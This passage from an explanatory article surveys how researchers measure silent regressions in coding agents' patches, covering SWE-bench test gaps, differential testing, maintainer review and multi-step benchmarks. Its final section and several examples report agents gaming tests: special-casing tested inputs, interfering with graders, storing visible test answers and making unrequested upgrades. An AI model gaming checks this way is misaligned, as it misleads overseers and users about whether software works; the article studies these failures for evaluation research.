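The example doesn't fully match the study's pattern, because it falls most steeply at the end, whereas Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found almost no change between the third and fourth quarters. Real projects may find bugs in bursts, such as after a release, and many stopped using agents well before the study ended.

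The reported statistics nevertheless suggest that the fall in the agents' bug rate isn't explained by better agents. Agents had a lower rate than people in both the second and third quarters, but the gap was narrower in the third. Since the agents' rate fell, people's rate must have fallen by more. Better agents wouldn't make people's PRs safer, but having less time to find bugs would make both groups look safer. Stricter review across the whole project would also lower both rates, and these figures can't rule that out.

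Because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues drew equal numbers from each quarter, this bias should largely cancel out in their comparison of agents with people. It remains in a study that pools commits from different dates, because agents' commits tend to be newer, as more developers use agents every month. In the example above, suppose people's PRs are spread evenly over the four quarters and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the agents' PRs fall in quarters 1 to 4. The measured rates are then 9.0% for agents and 11.0% for people, a ratio of 0.82, even though both have a true rate of 20%. The controls swatiahuja lists don't include commit date, so this bias could explain part of that analysis's result.

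The simplest remedy is to follow every change for the same length of time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count only repairs within 30 days and drop PRs that merged too late for 30 days of follow-up. In the example, a 30-day window would give a rate of 5.9% in every quarter, which is well below the true 20% but correctly shows no trend.

Survival analysis makes use of the newer changes too. For each day i after merging, let nᵢ be the number of changes that researchers are still following and that have not yet needed a repair, and let dᵢ be the number that get their first repair that day. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that reach day t without a repair is

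S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

A PR that merged ten days before the study ended counts towards the first ten terms and then drops out, so nobody has to assume it was free of bugs. Using this method, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues estimate that 4.5% of agents' merged PRs and 2.6% of people's need a verified repair by day 30. Rahman and colleagues apply the same method to changes to lines of code and follow each line for at least five months.

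A follow-up study can't count bugs that stay hidden until after it ends. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, half of the repairs made within 30 days came in the first week, so a 30-day window mostly captures faults that users or developers notice quickly. The storage driver bug in the Linux kernel went unfixed for four years. By the time a field study could count a model's bugs of that kind, the model would be long out of date, so an evaluator who wants to measure a current model's silent regressions has to test its patches more thoroughly at the start.

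## Checking a patch beyond the tests it passed

The usual ways to check a patch more thoroughly are to run the rest of the project's tests, write new ones, compare the patch's behaviour with the reference fix, or ask the project's maintainers to review it. Each catches faults that the original tests miss, but also rejects some good patches.

Plausible but incorrect patches were a problem before coding agents existed. In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues re-ran patches from early automatic repair programs. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, some of those patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed, because the original set-up had checked only a weak proxy for the correct output. Most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting the functionality that contained the bug. The same year, Edward Smith and colleagues gave repair programs one set of tests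 and tested the resulting patches on a second, independently written set. Many patches passed the first set but failed the second, as did some patches by novice programmers.

Adding tests can only reduce the number of patches that pass. Failing a new test shows that a patch is wrong only if the test itself is correct.

### Running all of the project's tests

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also ran the test files that SWE-bench skips because the original PR didn't edit them. They took 877 plausible patches that three tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified and looked for tests that passed with the reference fix but failed with the tool's patch. They reran those tests 20 times with the reference fix to remove flaky ones, and ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces.

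Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. One patch made Django write session data in an older format, but Django's existing function for reading that format couldn't decode the result.

The original PRs did not change these test files, so most of the tests in them check behaviour that already existed. That makes 7.8% a fairly direct measure of the regressions the benchmark missed. The check also rejects few good patches, because the maintainers wrote the tests and the reference fix passes them.

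It does rely on the grading program to read the test output correctly, and *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-bench's program often didn't. In one Django task, the output for a test ran over two lines, and the program recorded part of the second line, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Mistakes like this affected the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset. After the researchers corrected the program, 79 patches that had counted as passing on Verified turned out to have failed, as did 64 on Lite.

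A grading program can also report a regression that never happened. OpenAI describes a task from the code checker Pylint in which the new tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. If a patch solves the problem without defining that function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run. Because missing tests count as failures, any pass-to-pass tests in that file would look broken even if the patch broke nothing. An evaluator can avoid this by also running the test files from the base commit, leaving out any tests that the reference fix breaks.

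### How much of the changed code do tests run?

Even a full test suite can't catch a fault in code it never runs. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) rebuilt merged agent PRs from AIDev and recorded which added lines ran during testing. Where an agent had also changed the tests, they measured coverage with and without those test changes.

| | Java | Python |
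|---|---|---|
| Merged PRs measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Share of added lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| The same share in the median PR | 71.1% | 0% |
| PRs in which the agent also changed tests | 64 | 605 |
| Average coverage in those PRs without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average coverage in those PRs with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| PRs in which the agent's test changes raised coverage | 23 (35.9%) | 136 (22.5%) |

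In 64.8% of the Python PRs, the existing tests ran none of the added lines. Existing tests rarely call new functions, though, and a new function that nothing else uses can't break old behaviour, so bug fixes are more relevant to regressions. Among the Python PRs that included test changes, existing tests covered 36.4% of the added lines in bug fixes and 18.3% in new features. Existing tests therefore missed most of the code added in Python bug fixes too, at least in the 34 of 55 selected repositories that the researchers could build.

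About three-quarters of the Python PRs in which the agents failed to raise coverage contained new tests, but those tests ran code other than the lines the agent had added. Error-handling code was the least tested. Tests missed 81.0% of the added Python lines inside error-handling blocks and 86.0% of the Java ones, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

A test can run a line without checking that it behaves correctly. Every test of `parse_date` runs the harmful `split` line, so that patch has perfect coverage, yet none of the tests catches the regression. Coverage therefore sets only an upper limit on what tests can catch.

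### Writing more tests

Someone has to think of a new input to catch the date-parser regression. UTBoost uses GPT-4o for this. The model reads the issue, the code and the PR's tests, then chooses where to add a new test and writes it. The system runs the test on the reference fix and on each agent's patch, and two researchers review any case where the results differ.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new tests. For 23 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) failed the new tests. These percentages cover only tasks with known weaknesses, so they are poor estimates of the rate across the whole benchmark.

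One of the rejected patches was for Seaborn, a plotting library. To resolve the issue, the patch had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both inputs, `x` and `y`. The patched function raised an error in the new test, where values were missing only from `x`. The patch is an incomplete fix rather than a regression, because the function couldn't handle missing data before the patch either.

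A later system found weak tests in far more tasks. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe a method that attacks the test suite on purpose:

1. A model writes tests from the issue, the reference fix and the PR's own tests. It then loosens any test that depends on details of the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. A coverage tool shows which of these the tests don't run, and the model writes tests for them.
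3. The model writes variations on the reference fix that contain subtle faults but still pass the original tests. Three language-model judgements, decided by majority vote, establish whether each variation really behaves differently.
4. If a faulty variation passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If a harmless variation fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

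The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed, across 251 tasks, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The tests from step 1 alone exposed weaknesses in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that hadn't run raised this only to 198, while the deliberate faults raised it to 251, so choosing inputs that reveal faults evidently matters more than running every line.

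The researchers examined 100 of the 2,184 patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and 18 to smaller categories. These categories don't show how many patches caused a regression, because none of them separates new faults from existing ones. In one example, an issue asked Django's developers to pass the database password to a PostgreSQL program through an environment variable, which must be text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The new tests rejected 25 patches that didn't, because those patches fail on a password stored as a number. The patches caused a regression if numeric passwords worked before; otherwise, they only lack something the issue hadn't asked for. Running the same test on the base commit would show whether numeric passwords worked before.

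The method is also likely to miss regressions far from the change, because step 2 checks only the function or class that the patch edits.

The new tests have to stay hidden from the agent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment in which two models revised their patches using generated tests. For each model, the number of patches that passed those tests rose by 22. But when the researchers ran tests the models hadn't seen, the number of correct patches had risen by only 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9 for GPT-4o, so the other 14 and 13 passed the generated tests but were wrong.

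### Tests that are too strict

A new test can also reject a good patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches that the tests would reject. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. About a tenth of the tasks therefore account for almost a quarter of the rejections even after correction, so anyone reusing these tests should check those tasks first.

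Tests written by maintainers can have the same fault. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the Pylint example. In another 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention. For instance, one SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a PR that fixed three.

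OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed.

Tests that are too weak are harder to find this way. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers identified low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the company's AI-assisted review in 4.1%. Yet when Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the same benchmark, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The audit looked closely only at tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, partly from records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes a weak test is not recorded as a failure.

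In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether current models can write tests that are neither too weak nor too strict. They had 12 combinations of model and scaffold write tests for 619 tasks, then ran each set of tests on patches that agents had already produced for the same task. On average, a task had 45 patches that passed the benchmark's official tests and 89 that failed them.

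GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected the highest share of incorrect patches, 88.6%, but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Applied to 100 patches, 60 of them correct, these tests would reject about 35 of the 40 incorrect patches and about 30 of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were better balanced, rejecting 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones.

The study's main score is much stricter, counting a task only if the tests fail on the buggy code, pass on the reference fix and classify every other patch correctly. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest score, 9.2%. A single mistake among more than a hundred patches disqualifies a task, so the tests for the other 91% of tasks may still be useful.

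A test can be both too weak and too strict, as GPT-5.6-sol's was on a task from the web server Caddy. The issue concerned a setting that should accept several network addresses. The test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that counts as incorrect. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a patch that counts as correct.

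The study counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. A patch with a silent regression passes those tests, so a new test that catches the regression would be penalized for rejecting a "correct" patch. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by removing tasks whose official tests looked weak, but some of the apparent false rejections could still be cases where the new test caught a real regression.

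### Comparing a patch with the reference fix

In differential testing, an evaluator runs two versions of a program on the same input and looks for different results, without having to decide in advance what the right output is. This works even if the patches are written differently, as correct patches often are. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developer's fix.

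Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to do this for the same 877 patches. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests and traces which functions lead to the code that either patch changed. It keeps up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that are closest to the change.
2. It shows a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
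3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets up to two chances to repair it.
4. It runs each successful test 20 times with each patch and discards the test if neither patch passes every time.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Most of these patches had passed the project's full test suite.

| | PatchDiff found a difference | PatchDiff found none | Total |
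|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the full test suite | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| Passed the full test suite | 215 | 594 | 809 |
| **Total** | **260** | **617** | **877** |

PatchDiff missed 23 of the patches in the top row, so failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

Wang and colleagues then examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 solved the issue but broke something else, 6 were partial fixes, 3 made unnecessary changes in behaviour and 2 contained plain coding errors.

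One of the 11 comes from SymPy. With an option switched off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised an error about imaginary numbers. One tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the option was off. This fixed the error for ordinary points, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, which the program used to reject.

In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save certain figures to a file because each contained an object representing its drawing area. The tool's patch left that object out when saving, so the reloaded figure lacked it. With the reference fix, the object was available after reloading. The issue didn't specify which result the user wanted.

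If the 77 patches are typical, about 11% of the 877 plausible patches are certainly incorrect. If every undecided patch were also incorrect, the figure would be about 31%. The full test suite finds regressions in 7.8% of the plausible patches. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 11 damaging patches had already failed that suite. If none had, PatchDiff would add roughly 37 regressions across the 260 patches and bring the total to about 12%. Known regressions therefore affect about 8% to 12% of the plausible patches, not counting any among the undecided cases. The tools are now old, and a current agent's rate could be quite different.

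### Why a difference is not yet a regression

PatchDiff compares an agent's patch with the reference fix, but a regression is a change from the base commit. To tell whether a difference is a regression, an investigator has to run all three versions. Suppose that the maintainers' fix for `parse_date` also happened to reword an error message. Four agents' patches might then differ from it in these ways:

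| Input | Base commit | Reference fix | Agent's patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5 March 2026" | reads the date | reads the date | raises an error | Regression |
| "2026-03-05 2:30 PM" | raises an error | reads the date | raises an error | Incomplete fix |
| "2026-03-05T14:30" | raises an error | raises an error | reads the date | Extra behaviour that nobody asked for |
| "tomorrow" | old error message | new error message | old error message | Incidental change in the reference fix |

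Let B(x), R(x) and A(x) be the results of the base commit, the reference fix and the agent's patch for an input x. The most suspicious inputs are those for which

B(x) = R(x) ≠ A(x)

because the agent changed something that the maintainers left alone. The rule narrows the search but doesn't end it. The third row satisfies it too, and someone has to decide whether accepting the extra format does any harm. An input may also be one that the program never promised to handle. Two of the four patches that Wang and colleagues judged correct had differed from the reference fix only on inputs of this kind.

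Like SWE-bench's own grading, the rule also misses any regression that the reference fix shares.

Older repair research gives some idea of how often a difference is a false alarm. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that, among 257 patches earlier researchers had labelled correct, generated tests found 16 that behaved differently from the developer's fix. On closer inspection, 10 of the 16 had been mislabelled and the other 6 were false alarms. The 257 patches fixed isolated bugs in Java, where the right behaviour is usually clearer than in a GitHub issue.

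When there is no reference fix, as with an agent's PR on a live project, an evaluator can still compare the code's behavior before and after the change, but a useful PR will change some behavior on purpose. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that generates tests for the changed code, runs them on both versions and uses the PR's written description to classify each difference as intended or unintended. The tool found 19 real problems. Each PR took about 12 minutes of computing time and cost about a third of a cent. The approach depends on an accurate description. If an agent described the harmful patch as "simplify date parsing", a model might well accept the loss of written-out months as part of the simplification.

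### Asking maintainers

A project's maintainers know best what it should do. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 PRs by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. It didn't tell them whether an agent or a person had written each PR.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. They were probably stricter than the original reviewers in some cases, and some decisions must be matters of taste. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

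That doesn't mean that half of them were broken. For each refusal, maintainers chose a main reason:

- The patch doesn't solve the issue properly or contains bugs.
- The patch breaks other code.
- The code is of poor quality, for example because it is too long or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the second reason clearly describes a regression, and the third needn't involve any wrong behaviour. METR charts the reasons for each model without stating exact shares, but it reports that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality. A falling refusal rate could therefore reflect tidier code, with no change in how often a model introduces regressions.

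The review was also poorly suited to finding silent regressions. Maintainers couldn't run the project's automated tests, and METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. They had to find regressions by reading the code, where a tidy line like the one in the date parser is easy to approve. Each refusal was also recorded under one main reason, so a patch that failed to solve the issue and broke something else might not be counted as breaking anything.

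Maintainers' time is probably better spent on cases that other checks have already narrowed down. Wang and colleagues left 51 of 77 patches undecided because nothing in the issue or the repository showed what the users wanted. A maintainer who saw the input and the two different results might be able to say which result the users wanted.

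## Regressions that build up over a series of changes

Most of the checks described so far grade one patch to code that the project's developers wrote, then discard the patch. An agent working on a real project starts its next task from the code it has already changed, including anything it broke.

Suppose a project merges the agent's harmful date-parser patch, and the agent's next task is to import events from files with dates like "5 March 2026". With the developers' code, the agent would only need to call `parse_date`. Its own version rejects those dates, so the agent may write a second parser for the import feature and leave the first one broken. A single-patch benchmark would miss this because it ends before the second task.

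Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, describe a real case of a fault spreading this way. An agent working on the Python project `python_unidiff` got its first task wrong. It could solve the next task when it started from the developers' code, but not when it started from its own, because it reused its faulty logic.

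A series also provides more tests, because the tests for each finished task become tests of existing behaviour for every later one.

According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 resolved 97% of that benchmark's single-patch tasks in September. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 series of 5 to 15 connected tasks, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed a whole series in 18.5% of attempts. Each task in these series is far larger than a typical SWE-bench issue, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much harm comes from building on earlier mistakes.

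### Replaying a project's development

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-CI*, each from two commits in a Python project's history. They looked for stretches of history in which the project's dependencies stayed the same, so that one environment could run both commits. They dropped stretches with fewer than 1,000 changed lines or a difference of fewer than five passing tests, and kept the longest of the rest. On average, the two commits are 233 days and 71 commits apart.

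The agents start from the older commit and try to pass the newer commit's tests. They don't retrace the developers' 71 commits. Instead, two agents, normally running the same model, work in rounds:

1. The Architect reads the failing tests and the code, and writes up to five requirements that describe the behaviour the code should have.
2. The Programmer edits the code to meet them. It may read the tests but not run them.
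3. The benchmark runs the tests and passes the failures to the Architect.

The work ends when the agents have met all the requirements or after 20 rounds. The agents can read the tests, so the tests aren't held out. But the agents aren't allowed to run them, which stops the Programmer from catching its own regressions before a round ends, so agents in ordinary use might leave fewer regressions.

To score a version c of the code, let n(c) be the number of tests it passes, n₀ the number that pass at the start and n\* the number that pass at the target commit. The normalised change is

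a(c) = (n(c) − n₀) / (n\* − n₀) if n(c) ≥ n₀

a(c) = (n(c) − n₀) / n₀ otherwise

It runs from −1, when every test that passed at the start now fails, to 1, when the agents have closed the whole gap. EvoScore is a weighted average over the N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

With γ above 1, later rounds count for more. Chen and colleagues chose this weighting because they expected code that is hard to extend to hold an agent back most in the later rounds. Suppose 80 tests pass at the start and 100 at the target, and the agents have 90, 76 and 100 tests passing after rounds one, two and three. The normalised changes are 0.5, −0.05 and 1, so EvoScore is 0.48 with γ = 1 and 0.63 with γ = 2.

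EvoScore can hide regressions because it uses only the total number of passing tests. A round that repairs twelve tests and breaks two gets the same credit as one that repairs ten and breaks none.

### How often a series stays free of regressions

Chen and colleagues therefore also report the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test ever starts to fail. It was 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.5, but below 0.25 for most of the 20 models, all of which date from early 2026 or before.

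Even a small risk of regression per change adds up. If each change has a probability p of causing a regression, and the changes are independent, the chance of no regression in N changes is (1 − p)^N. With a 2% risk per change, the chance of no regression in 71 changes is 0.98^71, or about 24%.

| Risk per change | 5 changes | 20 changes | 71 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 49% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 24% |
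| 5% | 77% | 36% | 3% |

The zero-regression rate therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as on the agent's risk of causing a regression in each one. In SWE-CI, stronger models tend to finish early, while weaker ones often use all 20 rounds. As the bottom row shows, two models with the same 5% risk per round would have zero-regression rates of 0.77 and 0.36 if one finished in 5 rounds and the other took 20. An agent that changed nothing would have a perfect rate. Some of the Opus models' lead may come from needing fewer rounds.

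In practice, the outcomes of successive changes aren't independent. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps. Every series has at least five steps, so if each step had that chance of passing independently, the model would complete at most 0.568^5, or 6%, of the series. It completed three times as many, so its successes and failures cluster. Across all nine models, steps passed 70.2% of the time when the previous step had passed and 14.1% of the time when it had failed. A step can fail because the work is unfinished rather than because of a regression, but regressions probably cluster for similar reasons.

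One reason is that some projects are more fragile than others. Suppose the risk per change is 4% in half of all projects and zero in the rest. The average is still 2%, but after 71 changes about 53% of the projects have had no regression, compared with 24% if every project had the average risk. Another reason is that one regression can cause others, for example when an agent builds on a function that no longer works.

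A more general formula doesn't assume independence. Let hᵢ be the chance that change i causes a regression in a series that has had none so far. The zero-regression rate after N changes is then

Z(N) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N)

No factor is greater than 1, so the rate can only fall or stay level as a series gets longer, however the changes affect one another. An average risk over all changes includes those made after a regression. If those changes are riskier, putting that average into the simple formula will understate the share of clean series.

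The risk of a regression may also change during a series. It could rise as the code grows and only the harder work is left, or fall among series with no regressions so far because the fragile projects have already dropped out. Chen and colleagues report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. This is weak evidence of a rise, since a result of 12 or more would occur about a quarter of the time if each model were equally likely to go up or down.

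A fairer comparison would use the same number of changes for every model and report the risk of a regression at each position in the series, along with the number of series still without one. It should also count the regressions left at the end, because the zero-regression rate does not distinguish a break the agent repairs in the next round from one it never repairs.

### Damage that later work inherits

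*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the developers' route more closely. Its 98 tasks, called "milestones", come from seven projects in five programming languages. Each milestone is a group of related commits that serve one goal. Language-model agents grouped the commits and identified the dependencies between milestones, and people checked the task descriptions. The agent being tested keeps working on the same code, and a milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted those it depends on. After each submission, the benchmark tests a copy of the code with an average of 17 fail-to-pass and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests.

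The score separates new work from damage. Recall is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixes. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the tests it broke:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. An agent that fixes all 17 tests but breaks 17 others has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.51 and a score of 0.68.

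Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 38.0%. When each milestone started from the developers' code, scores were above 80%. Those scores are high partly because the team revised the descriptions until strong models could do most of the work in isolation. Both settings use the same descriptions, though, so the drop must come from the agent's earlier changes or the much longer session.

As the series went on, agents kept delivering new features at a steady pace, while precision levelled off. For Claude Opus 4.6, Deng and colleagues tracked each broken test through the rest of the series. Failures inherited from earlier milestones and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the problems, so much of the later damage was old damage that the agent had never repaired.

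Three of the examined patches show how this damage starts. In Dubbo, a framework for communication between services, a chain of handlers prepares the arguments for a function call. The task was to stop the last handler from decoding data streams. The developers made it accept a stream and skip the decoding, but the agent made it reject streams, which broke three existing tests.

The other two patches come from Nushell, a command-line shell, and passed their tests. One task was to report an error when a `break` command appears outside a loop. The developers added a check and exempted one known false alarm. The agent instead suppressed the error across every block of code and deleted the function that reports whether code is inside a loop. The tests passed only because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the error. In the other patch, the agent changed part of an error report from a structured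 value to plain text, so other code can no longer examine the type it describes.

Those two patches caused regressions if anything relied on what they removed. If nothing did, the harm appears only when a later task needs the deleted function or the structured value, and a benchmark that resets the code after each patch can't detect that.

Pan and colleagues measure the effect of inherited code more directly. They built 100 series of three tasks from 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. Every task began in a new session, so only the code differed. They tested five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

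| | From the developers' code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Later tasks whose own tests pass | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Later tasks whose own tests and all earlier tests pass | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The left-hand column is evidence of regressions, because the developers' code passes all the earlier tests and so the new patch must have caused any later failures. Judging by the two figures, about a quarter of the patches that solved the new task broke something an earlier task had established.

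In the right-hand column, 68% of the starting points already failed an earlier test. Some of these failures aren't regressions. In 28% of those cases, for example, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Only 1.9% of the tasks that began with such a failure ended with every test passing.

Later benchmarks suggest that agents seldom notice inherited errors. In *FeatureArc*, a benchmark of features that grow over 2 to 10 stages, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents did not notice an earlier error in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure. Telling the agent about a failure doesn't always help. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported failures back to 12 models, which fixed only 15.4% of failed stages within two attempts.

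Comparing behaviour before and after a change can catch a regression in time to reverse it. In one series that Zeng and colleagues ran, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, and the upgrade changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade.

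### Declining code quality

Code can also get worse without any change in what it does. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs from scratch and extend them through 196 checkpoints, each with a new specification. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to build on it at later checkpoints. The tests are hidden, and each checkpoint reruns all the earlier tests.

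GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models. It passed the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but passed both the new and the earlier tests at only 14.8%. So at almost half of the checkpoints where it passed the new tests, at least one earlier test failed, either because the agent had broken something or because it had never worked. Newer models have barely improved on these figures. GPT-6 Astra's best results on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* are 31.6% and 16.3%.

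Orlanski and colleagues measure quality separately from these tests. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. "Erosion" shows how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function f has a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. If a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 100 lines, and three with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each, the masses are 120, 20, 20 and 20, and erosion is 120/180, or 0.67.

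Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects. The human figure was similar for hobby projects and major frameworks. The agents' prompt asked only for a solution, so the comparison with human projects may exaggerate the difference.

Neither measure counts regressions. An agent could rewrite `parse_date` with tangled branches that raise erosion, even though the function still returns the right date for every input. The harmful one-line patch hardly affects either measure.

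Poor structure might still make later regressions more likely, but the evidence so far is weak. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common forms of bad code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which all tests passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Pan and colleagues found that when an agent's own code passed all the earlier tests, the agent did about as well on the next task as when it started from the developers' code. Each of their series has only three tasks, and the median reference fix is 17 lines, so the series may be too short for any harm from untidy code to appear.

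## Telling a genuine fix from test-gaming

A passing test shows that a patch produced the expected result, but not how the agent produced the patch. The agent may have repaired the fault, misunderstood it, tricked the grader or copied someone else's answer. Researchers often group several of these together as "reward hacking", although only some of them damage the software and the rest just raise the score.

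### Five ways to pass

An agent could pass the tests for the date-parser task in any of these ways.

| Way of passing | What the agent does | What happens to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | Strips a clock time from the end of the text | Dates with a time now work, and the old formats still do |
| Honest fix that fits only the tests seen | Keeps the text before the first space, believing that this removes only the time | "5 March 2026" stops working |
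| Special-casing | Writes code that recognises the tested date and returns the expected answer | Other dates with a time still fail |
| Interference with the grader | Changes the tests, or how they run, so that a failure counts as a pass | The bug remains, and the tests may no longer catch regressions |
| Retrieval of a known answer | Finds the maintainers' fix and copies it | The same as with the maintainers' fix |

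An honest but narrow fix is the most likely source of silent regressions, because it changes how the program handles ordinary input. Special-casing usually leaves existing behaviour alone, so its typical harm is that users still lack the feature they asked for. But it can also cause regressions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a Django task with two contradictory checks, which GPT-5 passed by changing how an error code compares with other text. Any other part of the program that checks the error code could now get a wrong answer.

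Interfering with tests doesn't necessarily break anything by itself, but it can hide whatever else the patch breaks. If a project merges weakened tests, they will also miss later regressions.

An agent that retrieves and copies an existing fix inflates its score, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can solve the problem itself. Strictly speaking, this isn't test-gaming, which means passing the tests without delivering the intended behaviour, since the copied fix works.

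### Where to draw the line

One option is to judge a patch by how it behaves on new tests of the same requirement. Users care whether the software works, and this criterion doesn't require guessing what the agent was thinking. It also exposes crude special-casing. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent asked to build a compiler produced 2,900 lines that stored answers to the visible tests, a trick that any new program would reveal.

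A retrieved fix, however, passes every fresh test that a genuine one would. Correct patches can also fail fresh tests that are too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that enforce details the task never states. The models flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. The top 30 submissions on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks, 61% passed when the researchers relaxed the tests. Some of those may still be wrong, since a relaxed test catches less, but their original failures were poor evidence that they were.

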